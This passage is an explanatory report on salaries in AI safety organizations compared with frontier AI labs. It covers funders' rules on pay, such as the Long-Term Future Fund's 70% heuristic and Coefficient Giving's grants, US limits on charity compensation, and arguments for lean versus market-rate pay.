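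METR pays other staff well too. It offered $285,548 to $428,581 to a cloud engineer with at least eight years of experience. METR's *General Counsel* lists a range of $328,380 to $402,048 for a lawyer with at least ten. Some amounts recur across advertisements. Two ranges start at $285,548, and the top of the lawyer's range, $402,048, is the bottom of the cyberforensics range. This suggests a single pay scale with fixed grades, although METR has not published one.

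METR's president, Chris Painter, told Business Insider that METR's pay was similar to the AI companies' but came without stock, according to a Chinese summary of the article, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). He was right about base salary at OpenAI, which advertised a safety research job at $295,000 to $445,000 in May 2026 (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*). METR's range starts slightly lower and ends higher. Anthropic paid more, advertising $350,000 to $850,000 in February 2026 for a *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)*, a job that probably overlaps with METR's work.

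### How organizations set their pay

METR offers "Base salaries competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page. In an older general call for applicants, dated January 2023 and still online in June 2026, it promised pay "competitive with Bay Area tech roles (excluding equity)". A salary that matches an ordinary software company's could be far below a lab's, so the newer phrase commits METR to paying more, and to raising its pay for as long as the labs raise theirs.

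METR also matches employees' retirement contributions up to 8% of salary, which would come to almost $23,000 for someone at the bottom of the June range, and provides lunch and dinner, relocation support and 21 weeks of parental leave. The labs offer many of the same benefits, so these do little to close the pay gap, though they do raise METR's loaded cost.

MATS benchmarked its salaries against the tax returns and against market data it bought from Payfactors, which sells employers data on what other employers pay. Kidd concluded that MATS's salaries were quite fair and reasonably competitive, but he was judging his own organization's pay and didn't give the salaries.

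Each benchmark has a weakness. General market data cover thousands of employers but probably few that hire people to do research on frontier models. Comparing AI safety organizations with each other avoids that problem, but it can't show whether the whole field pays too little or too much. If every organization aims to pay slightly more than the average of the others, salaries will rise even if nothing else changes.

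Apollo Research promises a "market competitive salary" but doesn't specify the market. If an organization instead set its pay at a fixed share of industry pay, the salary would still depend heavily on which employer it chose to copy and whether it counted equity. For example, a 70% share would be $259,000 based on the midpoint of OpenAI's advertised range, $420,000 based on the midpoint of Anthropic's, and $700,000 based on the $1m total compensation that Epoch AI estimates for an OpenAI researcher.

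### London, the Bay Area and China

Apollo Research, in London, pays a midpoint of about $202,000, roughly half of METR's, though both organizations test frontier models. In San Francisco, the Center for AI Safety pays its senior research engineers a midpoint of $200,000, and FAR.AI's midpoint is the same. Apollo Research pays no less than either, and it adds equity. The gap therefore seems to reflect unusually high pay at METR rather than low pay in London, though one London employer is too few to show how much location matters.

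The pay gap with the labs is also no smaller in London. Average wages at OpenAI's London office, excluding equity, are more than five times the £150,000 midpoint at Apollo Research, though that average probably includes bonuses. Researchers in London don't have to move to California for lab pay.

China has hardly any paid independent AI safety work. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, describes AI safety as a well-paid career in San Francisco, Washington and London but closer to a hobby in China. Graduates there who worry about AI risk can look for one of a few posts or a poorly funded PhD, but most are expected to find another job.

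ChinaTalk blames a lack of money more than attitudes. China has hundreds of billionaires, but its charities received only about $21bn in donations in 2023, mostly for established causes such as health and education. Charities in the United States received $557bn. China's 2016 Charity Law puts charities under the leadership of the Communist Party. Another law from the same year requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, so an American funder can't simply send a seed grant to a group of researchers in Beijing.

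State-backed institutions therefore do most of the safety work, alongside other tasks. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, has a safety program but also develops its own models. China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in other countries is a network of people who already had jobs at universities and research institutes. ChinaTalk considers this work important but doubts that it leaves room for the strange or unpopular questions that a small independent nonprofit can spend years on.

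### Fellowships and internships

Many people enter the field through a fellowship, a short paid program in which they do research with a mentor. Redwood Research refers people who want a fellowship to MATS or to the Astra Fellowship at Constellation, a research center in Berkeley. MATS pays its fellows $6,400 a month and covers housing, meals and travel, according to an announcement of the early 2027 program on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The stipend comes to about $17,700 over the 12-week program.

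Over a full year, the stipend would be $76,800, slightly more than Timaeus's lowest salary in 2025 and about 50% more than the roughly $50,000 that Epoch AI cites for a postdoc. Fellows also get free housing in Berkeley or London, so they may live better than either Timaeus's lowest-paid employee or a postdoc. Each fellow also gets $8,000 a month to spend on compute, which is more than the monthly stipend.

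METR's *Platform Engineer Intern* position offers $150 an hour from August 31 to December 18, 2026. At 40 hours a week, that comes to $96,000 for 16 weeks, or $312,000 at a yearly rate. The weekly pay is about four times the MATS stipend, before housing and meals, and the yearly rate is higher than FAR.AI's top advertised salary for a senior engineer. MATS teaches people who want to enter the field, while METR's intern runs software that METR depends on and may get a permanent job.

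A founder could test a new researcher cheaply by taking on someone from a fellowship. But after the program ends, the researcher can apply to METR or a lab, and the stipend doesn't indicate what salary they will expect.

### How large is the gap?

The pay gap between the labs and the safety organizations is smaller when measured by base salary. The midpoint of the advertised range for safety roles is $370,000 at OpenAI and $600,000 at Anthropic. The first two rows of the table below show these figures divided by the midpoints at METR, FAR.AI and Timaeus, so a ratio of 2 means that the lab pays twice as much.

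The last three rows use the $1m total compensation of a mid-level OpenAI researcher, with the equity counted at zero, half and all of its face value. As before, the $1m is split into $340,000 of cash and $660,000 of equity. The split seems plausible because the cash is close to $370,000, the midpoint of the advertised range.

| What the lab pays | METR ($394,000) | FAR.AI ($200,000) | Timaeus, 2025 ($105,000) |
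|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, advertised salary: $370,000 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Anthropic, advertised salary: $600,000 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 5.7 |
| OpenAI, equity worth nothing: $340,000 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| OpenAI, equity at half value: $670,000 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 6.4 |
| OpenAI, equity at full value: $1m | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.5 |

The ratio of OpenAI's pay to a safety organization's pay ranges from slightly less than 1 to almost 10. Using OpenAI's total compensation, with equity counted in full, instead of its advertised salary multiplies every ratio by 2.7. The choice of safety organization changes the ratio even more, because METR pays almost four times as much as Timaeus did.

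These midpoint comparisons are rough. Timaeus's range is from 2025, and the organization may pay more now. A senior engineer at FAR.AI could have more experience than a mid-grade researcher at OpenAI, in which case the pay gap at equal experience is wider than the table shows. Income tax takes a larger share of higher salaries, so every ratio above 1 would be smaller after tax.

The ratio can also change after someone accepts a job. Suppose an engineer joined Anthropic in June 2025 on a salary of $600,000, with shares then worth $100,000 a year. Their total compensation was 3.5 times FAR.AI's midpoint when they joined, and would be more than 13 times the midpoint at the price of Anthropic's first trade.

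## How do funders set or limit salaries in first grants?

A new organization's salaries depend heavily on what its funder will pay for, because the first grant usually covers all its costs. Few AI safety funders have published a rule on pay. The Long-Term Future Fund, which gave small grants to individuals and new projects, said in 2023 that it aimed for roughly 70% of what the applicant would earn in industry. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving told founders they could pay competitive salaries but gave no percentage. Most other funders seem to limit salaries only indirectly, for instance by keeping their grants small.

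### The 70% heuristic

The Long-Term Future Fund was part of EA Funds, a group of funds that make grants on behalf of donors. Much of its money went to AI safety, often as stipends, which are payments to one person for a period of research or study. Caleb Parikh, then the director of EA Funds, described how the fund's managers set the amounts. Once a manager had decided that an applicant was worth funding, a common procedure was to:

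1. Estimate what the applicant would earn for similar work in industry, in the place where they planned to work.
2. Compare the applicant's request with 70% of that salary.
3. If the two were close, grant the request.
4. If they were far apart, consider raising or lowering the amount, taking into account the applicant's track record and similar factors.

Managers were more likely to cut a high request than to raise a low one. The fund's chair and Parikh then reviewed the grant size. Parikh called the 70% a heuristic, which managers used especially for new, unproven applicants.

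According to Parikh, many grantees could easily find jobs in big tech or finance, and some could earn over $400,000 a year doing similar research at AI labs. He expected lower grants to push some of them into those jobs. He also noted that grantees went without the health insurance, office space and job security that an employer provides. The fund didn't pay more because it wanted to conserve its money and discourage "grifters", and it hoped that 70% would let people change careers without a huge sacrifice.

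Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, used the same figure, which he described as industry pay minus 30%. He liked it because applicants could work out what to request without much negotiation. He also worried that some people would seek a grant to avoid close supervision, and a discount makes doing so less attractive.

Habryka thought that self-employed people should get 20% to 40% more than employees, because they pay for their own insurance, payroll taxes and administration. If a manager increases the 70% by this much, the grant comes to between 84% and 98% of the industry salary, or $168,000 to $196,000 for someone who could earn $200,000. The grantee is still taking a pay cut of about 30%, because the extra money covers costs that an employer would otherwise have paid.

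### Seventy percent of which salary?

Suppose an applicant could earn $200,000 at an ordinary software company and $400,000 at a frontier lab. A salary set at 70 percent of outside pay would be $140,000 based on the software company and $280,000 based on the lab, and a seed grant would pay for half as many people at the higher salary.

The phrase "similar work" in Parikh's procedure leaves unclear which job to use for comparison. The closest match for an AI safety researcher may well be a safety job at a lab, but only some applicants could get one, and the manager has to guess which. The procedure also doesn't specify whether industry pay includes equity, which at a lab can matter more than the difference between 70% and 100%.

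Grant managers are reluctant to raise low requests, so the applicant's own guess at a suitable salary matters. An applicant who asks for $140,000 will probably get about that much whether the manager compares the request with pay at labs or at software companies. An applicant who asks for $280,000 may get it if the manager compares it with lab pay, but will probably get less if the manager compares it with software company pay. Two equally good researchers could get very different stipends because only one of them knew what labs pay.

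One large grant gives a rough idea of Habryka's benchmark. In April 2023 the fund approved $220,000 for a year of research by Alexander Turner, who studies how AI systems acquire their goals. If that was 70% of an industry salary, the salary was about $314,000. If it also included an extra 20% to 40% for self-employment, the salary was between $224,000 and $262,000. Either way, the benchmark was well below the $400,000 that Parikh thought some grantees could earn at a lab.

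### Should the benchmark be academic pay?

When the fund published its procedure, a commenter asked why it didn't offer what grantees would earn in academia, since most individual grantees seemed to be doing academic research, and pointed to the University of California's salary scale.

The reply was that professors get much of their reward as prestige, tenure and power over their graduate students, none of which the fund could offer. Like a company, it could only pay in money, so a company was the better comparison.

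Other commenters doubted that academic pay was so low. One looked up a computer science professor at Berkeley who earned over $300,000, not counting any consulting. Another found a professor who earned about $150,000, apparently in the second year of the job. The salary scale covers all ten University of California campuses, most of them in cheaper places than Berkeley. But most of the fund's grantees were between graduate student and early professor, so the salaries of famous professors aren't a good guide.

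The reply about prestige is strongest for applicants who would give up tenure by choosing a grant over a faculty job. It is weaker for postdocs, who have no tenure and earn around $50,000 by Epoch AI's estimate. With an academic benchmark, the fund would also still have to guess which job the applicant could get. By the commenters' figures, a Berkeley assistant professor earns slightly more than 70% of a $200,000 software salary, and a postdoc earns about a third of it.

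### What the fund paid

The table shows some of the fund's grants from 2022 and early 2023, converted to a yearly amount per person. Some grants may have covered small expenses as well as living costs.

| Purpose | Length | Grant | Per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Turner's research | 12 months | $220,000 | $220,000 |
| Three founders building Manifold, a forecasting site | 4 months | $200,000 | $200,000 |
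| One person moving into technical AI safety | 6 months | $65,000 | $130,000 |
| One researcher developing an agenda on using language models for safety work | 12 months | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Four researchers continuing a MATS project | 6 months | $167,480 | $84,000 |
| One person studying and starting a research group in Buenos Aires | 6 months | $6,000 | $12,000 |

The highest yearly amount is 18 times the lowest. Location explains part of this difference, since the managers compared each request with local salaries, and experience probably explains more. But the managers seldom raised low requests, so some grants may also be small because the applicants asked for little.

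In March 2023 the fund also gave a new organization $195,000 in seed funding for one year of interpretability research, the study of what happens inside AI models. If the founder took a salary of $140,000, taxes and benefits would bring the cost to about $175,000 (using the worked example's loading factor of 1.25), leaving $20,000 for everything else. Two people splitting the whole grant would get salaries of about $78,000 each. A single founder paid $280,000 would use up the grant in less than seven months.

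The fund was short of money at the time. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to AI safety, had collapsed in November 2022. By July 2023 the fund had less than $1m in reserve, after spending about $1m a month in the spring, and had put about 40% of the grants it wanted to make on hold. Habryka wrote that it might be better to cut stipends substantially and accept losing some talented people, so that the field could survive future shocks. He was very unsure, partly because growing public concern about AI might bring in more donations.

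### The fund in 2026

The Long-Term Future Fund is closing. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that its managers wanted to work on other things, that some of the grants they were most excited about were legally awkward for the charity that housed the fund, and that other funders had begun making many grants in the same areas. In August 2026, the managers had about $3.7m left to distribute. They allocated about $2.8m to existing applicants and similar projects and $0.9m to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

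The successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a new team and hasn't announced that it will use the 70% heuristic. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the fund expects grants above $300,000 to be rare and doesn't plan to make any above about $1m. Its predecessor made more than 820 grants worth just under $35m in total, an average of about $43,000. The new fund has promised quarterly reports on what it funds and why, which should show whether its stipends differ much from those in the table.

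### Coefficient Giving's answer on pay

Project Tailwind, the call for founders that Coefficient Giving opened in September 2026, does not specify a percentage for salaries. Coefficient Giving says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that founders can pay themselves and their teams competitive salaries. It considers talent the most important constraint on what the field can achieve. It wants founders to earn enough to focus on the work and to offer salaries high enough to "compete for top talent". It also invites people whose main hesitation is pay to get in touch, because this is "usually a solvable problem".

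Project Tailwind has three sizes of grant:

| Stage | Amount | Time it should cover |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000–$2m | 9–18 months |
| Seed | $2m–$20m | 18–36 months |
| Scale | $20m–$200m or more | not specified |

The smallest pre-seed grant would pay one founder $200,000 a year for nine to ten months, if there were no other costs. The largest would pay two founders $400,000 a year each for 18 months, with $500,000 left over. Pre-seed grants can therefore cover lab-level base salaries for a very small team, but not lab-level total compensation.

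The word "competitive" doesn't tell founders whom to compete with. Coefficient Giving's launch post strongly suggests frontier labs, because it argues that many people, especially current staff at those labs, could have more impact by starting their own projects. An engineer considering leaving OpenAI will compare any salary with OpenAI's. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) also describes encouraging existing grantees to ask for more, including money for higher salaries.

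Coefficient Giving does expect founders to accept some loss of pay. Its *Project Tailwind* asks for people who care more about solving big problems than making big profits. A founder could read that as a reason to request less than a lab would pay, and a grantmaker could use it as a reason to refuse a very high salary, but founders won't know what salary is too high until someone requests it.

Coefficient Giving's views on pay may have a lot to do with its budget. It committed $168m to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field in 2024, $351m in 2025, and $352m in August 2026 alone. It expects more philanthropic money to arrive and wants the field to have organizations that can spend it well. Habryka was considering lower stipends in 2023 because money was scarce, and the same reasoning supports higher salaries when qualified people are scarcer than money.

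Before Project Tailwind, this funder had offered seed funding for new research organizations through *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which had a budget of about $40m. It issued the call in early 2025, when it was still called Open Philanthropy.

A recent $10m grant will help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute where mathematicians will work on AI safety. The institute hopes to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians in the Bay Area by January 2027, according to Astral Codex Ten. If the $10m had to cover all of the institute's costs for one year, it would come to between $333,000 and $1m per mathematician. Coefficient Giving calls the grant an initial one, so more money may follow.

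Funders that decide quickly have less time to negotiate salaries. A typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The funder still expects to reject many good proposals, so a founder with an expensive budget could lose the whole grant instead of getting a smaller one.

### What other AI safety funders do

None of the other main funders of new AI safety organizations appears to have a fixed salary cap.

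The Survival and Flourishing Fund's conditions for its 2026 round are mainly about legal status. A nonprofit must be a charity or have a fiscal sponsor, a company must already be incorporated, and an individual can't apply without a sponsor. Recommenders read the applications and advise the fund on how much each should get. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), who had served as a recommender three times, wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he had so little time he relied heavily on rules of thumb, even though he worked far more than the required hours. Recommenders are therefore unlikely to check each salary against market data, though they can recommend less money if they find a budget extravagant.

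Habryka now runs Lightcone Commons, a platform on which several funders share applications and evaluators. It expects to distribute between $15m and $25m in its first round, including some of the Long-Term Future Fund's remaining money. He has not made the 30% discount a rule there. Habryka (2026) promises in *Lightcone Commons* that the platform will not constrain what evaluators recommend, though each funder can restrict how its own money is used.

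Under this system, a funder who thinks an organization's salaries are too high can stop contributing, but can't prevent a more generous funder from paying for them. If one funder would give a project up to $100,000 and another would give up to $150,000, they split the first $100,000 in proportion to their total giving, and the second funder pays the last $50,000 alone.

On Manifund, anyone can read a budget and object to a salary. Regrantors can also push budgets up, as Joel Becker did with Lyptus Research. Donors can fund only part of a request, as they did with Timaeus, and the founder then has to decide whether to cut salaries, cut staff or fund fewer months.

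The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, started in 2023, pools money from several donors for urgent projects. It does not seem to have published a rule on pay. The UK government's AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, which offered grants of up to £1m when it launched in 2025. A £1m grant would pay one researcher for more than five years at the middle of Apollo Research's salary range, but for only about one year at the average wage in OpenAI's London office.

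### How a fixed cap works

The best-known formal cap is at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research funder. Its grants may not pay anyone at a yearly rate above a certain level of the federal executive pay scale, which was $225,700 in 2025. The cap applies only to salary, so the grant can also pay for benefits and overhead.

The cap limits what the grant pays, and the employer can add money from elsewhere. If a university pays a professor $400,000 and the professor spends half of their time on an NIH project, the university can charge the grant half of the $225,700 cap, or $112,850. It has to cover the other $87,150 of that half of the salary from other funds.

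A hospital or university can often use clinical fees, tuition or its endowment to pay the part of a salary above the NIH limit. A new AI safety organization usually has only one grant, so a similar limit would in effect be its maximum salary. The bottom of METR's June 2026 range, $285,548, is above the NIH limit. Most of FAR.AI's range and all of Timaeus's range for 2025 are below it.

A cap and a percentage affect the same two people very differently. The table assumes that the employer would match each person's industry salary if the funder allowed it.

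| | Could earn $200,000 | Could earn $400,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of industry salary | $140,000 | $280,000 |
| NIH cap of 2025 | $200,000 | $225,700 |
| Industry salary in full | $200,000 | $400,000 |

The cap covers an ordinary engineer's full salary but cuts the salary of someone with a lab offer by almost half. It is simple to apply because nobody has to estimate what each person could earn. However, it would hurt hiring most where the pay gap between AI safety organizations and labs is largest.

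### Limits that nobody calls a cap

A small maximum grant limits pay even if the funder has no opinion on salaries. The table shows how long grants of various sizes could support one founder at each of the two salaries from the 70% example, assuming a loading factor of 1.25 and no other costs.

| Grant | At $140,000 a year | At $280,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000, the most available in a grantmaking.ai round | 3.4 months | 1.7 months |
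| $150,000, the usual upper limit at the Transformative AI Fund | 10.3 months | 5.1 months |
| $200,000, the smallest pre-seed grant in Project Tailwind | 13.7 months | 6.9 months |

In July 2026, the grantmaking.ai platform announced a $1m round, with grants of $5,000 to $50,000, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441*. A founder can pay themselves at a high rate from such a grant for only a few weeks, so most will choose a lower salary and more time to show results.

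Funders also compare cost with likely benefit. One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund used as a benchmark a "breakeven" grant, one that was only just worth making. If a new request cost twice as much, the manager asked whether two breakeven grants would do more good. For example, if a breakeven grant is $70,000 for six months of one researcher's time, an applicant who asks for $140,000 for the same six months has to look twice as valuable as the breakeven researcher. This test allows any salary for someone who seems good enough, but it puts new people with little track record at a disadvantage.

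The standard a grant must meet depends on how much money the fund has. When the fund raised its standards at the end of 2022, its managers estimated that the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year. Linchuan Zhang, who had recommended the Manifold grant, noted in 2023 that the opportunity cost of spending $200,000 was much higher than when he approved it.

Other funders look at each line of the budget. *Launching Lightspeed Grants Apply by July 6th* asked applicants for a rough breakdown that listed their salary separately from taxes, contractors and software. Applicants who would live on the grant had to budget for their full payroll cost, including self-employment taxes. A reviewer can then spot an unusually high salary, or a founder who forgot taxes and asked for too little.

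### What counts as reasonable pay for a US charity?

US law also limits what charities can pay, regardless of what their funders allow, though it doesn't set an amount. Compensation must be "reasonable", which tax rules define roughly as what similar organizations would ordinarily pay for similar services in similar circumstances. The comparison can include for-profit companies.

The penalties apply to insiders, people with substantial influence over the charity. Directors and chief executives are insiders, and founders usually are. If a charity pays its founder $400,000 and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) establishes that $300,000 was the most it could reasonably pay, the founder has to return the extra $100,000 with interest and pay a tax of $25,000. A founder who doesn't return the money in time can owe a further tax of $200,000. Directors who knowingly approved the salary can owe tax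 as well.

A board can protect itself and the founder by following a procedure that requires the IRS to presume the salary is reasonable unless it finds evidence to the contrary. Directors with no conflict of interest must approve the salary in advance, after collecting suitable data on comparable pay and relying on it. They must also promptly record the decision, including who was present, how they voted, what data they used and where they got it.

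Conflicts of interest are a problem for new organizations because the founders often make up most of the board. Two co-founders can't approve each other's salaries under this procedure, since each benefits from the other's vote. They need outside directors to decide for both, and these are easier to recruit before the first payday.

Boards can compare pay using salary surveys, salaries at similar organizations and written job offers from similar institutions competing to hire the same person. A charity with yearly income below $1m needs figures from only three comparable organizations. For a technical founder in the Bay Area, a board could use METR's advertised range, FAR.AI's range and the $321,000 that the Center for AI Safety paid its executive director in 2024. A salary of $250,000 would be in line with these figures. A board would find it much harder to justify paying $1m in cash to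 match a lab's combined salary and equity, because it would have to defend a value for lab shares that the founder may never be able to sell.

An offer from a lab is useful evidence, but a lab with thousands of employees isn't very similar to a nonprofit with four, so a careful board would also want figures from other nonprofits. Most researchers who aren't managers or directors don't count as insiders, so the penalties are less of a concern for their salaries, though the charity still can't pay them unreasonable amounts.

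If the organization uses a fiscal sponsor, the sponsor is usually the legal employer. Founders should ask about the sponsor's pay policy before they promise anyone a salary.

Grants to companies raise a further difficulty because a founder can benefit twice, from the salary the grant pays and from shares that the work makes more valuable. For example, the Long-Term Future Fund approved $200,000 for Manifold's three founders before they had decided whether to set up a nonprofit or a company, and they later chose a company. In 2023, a commenter asked the fund how it kept a founder's combined benefit within proper limits.

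Founders sometimes take very little pay in the first year, as Sean Peters did at Lyptus Research. A US charity can make up the difference later, but its board should record the underpayment at the time, along with its intention to correct it. Otherwise the later payment may look like an unusually high salary for the year it is paid.

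## Should a new organization pay lean or market rates?

Within its funder's limits, a new organization has to choose between lean pay and pay closer to what other employers offer. Effective altruists have argued about this for years, mostly on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and mostly about charities in general. AI safety organizations compete for staff with much richer employers than most charities do, and after the Anthropic listing they may also have much more money to spend.

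### The case for lean pay

Lean pay lets a grant cover more people or last longer. The $2m grant in the worked example pays for six people at $150,000 but only three at $300,000. The argument for lean pay depends on a founder finding six suitable people at the lower salary, and on those six getting more done than three people at the higher one.

Salaries may also be higher than they need to be. *Jobs at EA organizations are overpaid here is why*, an essay on the EA Forum, attributes this to competition between charities. Suppose a charity values a researcher's work at $500,000 a year, and the researcher would accept $120,000. If a second charity wants the same person, each gains by outbidding the other, which can push the salary far above $120,000 for the same work. New organizations do worst because older ones have more money to bid. The essay adds that meaningful work, like-minded colleagues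 and status in the community are also rewards, so a charity that matches outside employers' salaries is overpaying.

One proposed remedy is for a field's grantmakers or charities to agree on a salary formula. American charities that agreed on wages could break antitrust law, which doesn't exempt nonprofits. A formula would also do little to hold down pay for technical jobs in AI safety, where the highest bidder is usually a lab, though it might do so for people whose skills companies value less, such as philosophers.

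A commenter replied that salaries were far below the value employers put on the work and below what many staff could earn in software or consulting. The essay relies on personal observation and suggests an anonymous survey of the pay staff accepted and the pay they would have accepted.

Lean pay might also screen out applicants who come mainly for the money. *Remuneration in effective altruism* (2022), Stefan Schubert's summary of eight of his posts, argues for substantial pay and drew this objection. A commenter who runs a small charity wrote that someone who demands $150,000 or walks away sounds more like a corporate lawyer than an altruist. Schubert doubts that accepting low pay says much about commitment. He argues that some committed people would refuse a low salary, and that many people who work for other charities would accept one without sharing the organization's aims. Economists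 have run field experiments on whether lower pay screens applicants this way, with mixed results.

Insisting on sacrifice also shrinks the pool of candidates. *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* imagines that the Centre for Effective Altruism had asked candidates for chief executive to pledge everything they earned above a modest income to charity. The candidates would have been committed, but the essay calls this foolish for a job in which getting the best person matters so much. Hiring a new organization's first research lead is a similar case.

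The first salary tends to set the scale for later ones. Suppose an organization with three researchers on $150,000 hires a fourth at $300,000. If it raises the other three to match, the hire and the raises together add $937,500 a year to the wage bill, including taxes and benefits. That is five times the cost of another person on $150,000. Unequal pay avoids this, but on a team of four, people soon find out what their colleagues earn. An organization that starts lean and later needs an expensive specialist has the same problem, which is a reason not to start too low.

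Lean salaries make it easier for a new organization to do without one rich funder. Four people on $150,000 each cost $750,000 a year in all, or five grants at the Transformative AI Fund's usual upper limit. At $300,000 each, the organization would need ten such grants. By one estimate from early 2025, more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, and many organizations relied on it for about 80% of their budgets. Good Ventures had recently stopped funding several kinds of work, including many think tanks outside the United States.

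Coefficient Giving has since taken on more donors. It gave over $1bn in 2025, according to *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026), and Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research center on philanthropy, that over $200m of that came from people other than her and Moskovitz. But if the same grantmakers advise all these donors, an organization they turn down may lose every donor at once.

Donors may also trust an organization less if its staff live well on donated money. Schubert is more ambivalent about this argument than about screening. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) describes effective altruism as still reckoning with the collapse of FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried. Top salaries at US charities are also public. But AI safety organizations get most of their money from a few wealthy people who know what labs pay, and many of the new donors will be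 lab employees who earn more than anyone they fund. Lean pay probably matters more for charities that rely on small donations from the public.

The last argument concerns fairness to other charities. Sharp's *Building the Talent Market to Meet New Philanthropic Ambitions* (December 2026) described funders with AI wealth recruiting skilled people from nonprofit and global development organizations at salaries those organizations could never pay. An AI safety organization that pays its operations manager a tech-company salary does the same on a smaller scale. The argument applies less to its machine learning researchers, who would seldom have worked for a development charity anyway. A commenter on the EA Forum took the opposite view, that higher salaries are good because most nonprofits pay too little.

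### The case for market-rate pay

Schubert mainly argues that effective altruists respond to money like everyone else. He expects higher pay to attract better recruits and improve their work enough to outweigh the cost. He would pay more for the jobs that matter most instead of raising every salary equally. He says that his evidence is anecdotal and that economists should study the question.

The commenter who runs a charity wanted evidence that higher pay attracts new candidates, since it might only move the best people from one effective altruist organization to another. Hiring someone from OpenAI adds a person to the AI safety field, but hiring someone from FAR.AI doesn't. Raising salaries across the field would therefore be worth little unless it drew people out of companies or universities, or kept people from leaving.

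Researchers may also differ so much in ability that salaries hardly matter by comparison. Epoch AI's superstar theory suggests this, though nobody has measured the differences well. A commenter on the essay about overpaid jobs compared charities with early Google, where each employee affected a huge number of users. The commenter argued that if Google had paid nonprofit salaries because its work was so valuable, it would have lost more by failing to recruit selfish people than it saved on altruistic ones. Another commenter replied that Google doesn't rely on its staff wanting to help others. The first commenter also pointed out that altruistic staff can ask for less or donate the difference. But some of the difference goes to tax first, and most people wouldn't give all of it away.

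OpenAI is the best-known nonprofit that hired top researchers by paying them high salaries. It spent $11m in its first year, including over $7m on salaries and benefits, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI experts’ salaries are topping $1 million*, which draws on the New York Times' reading of OpenAI's tax filing. One researcher received more than $1.9m in 2016, and another, Ian Goodfellow, received more than $800,000 for part of the year. Together they received more than a third of the spending on salaries and benefits.

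OpenAI could afford high salaries because it started with very rich backers, so its example is of little help in deciding how to spend a $2m grant. Top pay has also risen, and Epoch AI estimates that superstar researchers now earn over $30m a year, more than fifteen times what OpenAI's best-paid researcher got in 2016. Even for OpenAI, high cash salaries weren't enough, and in 2019 it set up a for-profit arm that could raise investment and give its staff equity.

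Low pay can select for people with savings. A programmer who could earn $200,000 and accepts $50,000 gives up three quarters of that income. Someone with savings, a high-earning partner or no children can do that more easily than someone equally committed who supports their parents. Lyptus Research got through early 2026 partly because Sean Peters had savings to spend. This argument against low pay is much weaker at $140,000 than at $50,000, and many defenders of lean pay agree that a salary should cover the needs of employees and their families.

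People who worry about money may work less well and are more likely to leave. Suppose a researcher quits halfway through an 18-month grant, the organization takes four months to replace them, and the new person needs three months to become useful. The organization loses seven months of work, or 39% of what it planned for that post. A higher salary is cheap if it prevents this, but a raise of $50,000 won't keep someone who has an offer of $1m.

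Founders' time is often a new organization's scarcest resource. If a founder on $150,000 freelances one day a week to pay the mortgage, the organization loses a fifth of their working time, worth $37,500 a year with taxes and benefits. A $30,000 raise costs the same once taxes and benefits are included, so it would be worthwhile if it ended the freelancing. Few founders on $150,000 need to freelance, so the argument mainly applies to those who pay themselves almost nothing.

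### How much better must an expensive hire be?

If salaries are the only cost, a founder with a fixed grant who can fill every post at $150,000 should hire someone at $300,000 only if that person does at least as much useful work as two people at the lower salary.

A hire on double the salary can be less than twice as good and still be worth the money, because each researcher also needs compute, software and travel. If salaries and taxes make up 75% of the cost of employing someone on $150,000, the share in Timaeus's budget, doubling the salary raises the total cost by 75%. The more expensive hire then needs to be 1.75 times as good. If salaries and taxes make up 50%, as at Lyptus Research, the figure is 1.5.

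The calculation changes when the founder can't fill every post, or when the money has no better use. Leaving the other costs aside again, the person on $150,000 costs $281,250 over 18 months. If their work is worth four times what that money would achieve in its next best use, it is worth $1.125m, a gain of $843,750. The person on $300,000 costs $562,500, so to produce the same gain their work has to be worth $1.406m, only 1.25 times as much.

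If the post stays empty for six months at $150,000 but fills at once at $300,000, the cheaper hire works for only 12 months and the gain falls to $562,500. The more expensive hire can match that gain with work worth $1.125m, so they only need to be as good as the cheaper one.

In general, if the cheaper person's work is worth V times its cost and the post stays empty for a fraction e of the grant, the break-even point is:

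(2 + (1 − e) × (V − 1)) ÷ V

The table gives results for several values of V. A figure below 1 means a slightly weaker person at $300,000 would still be the better choice.

| Value of the work compared with its cost (V) | Both posts fill at once | Cheaper post stays empty for 6 of 18 months | Cheaper post never fills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
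| 10 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

In the top row, the work is worth only what it costs. Leaving the post empty does no harm there, because the unspent money does just as much good elsewhere. In the lower rows, the months of work lost to a vacancy matter more relative to the salary.

The table leaves out the effect on colleagues' pay. If three colleagues earning $150,000 have to be raised to the new hire's salary, the expensive hire costs five times as much as the cheaper one. At V = 4, the expensive hire then has to be twice as good, even if either post could be filled immediately. The comparison also depends on the founder being able to tell who is better, because a high salary attracts more applicants but someone still has to choose between them.

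### Are people or money scarcer?

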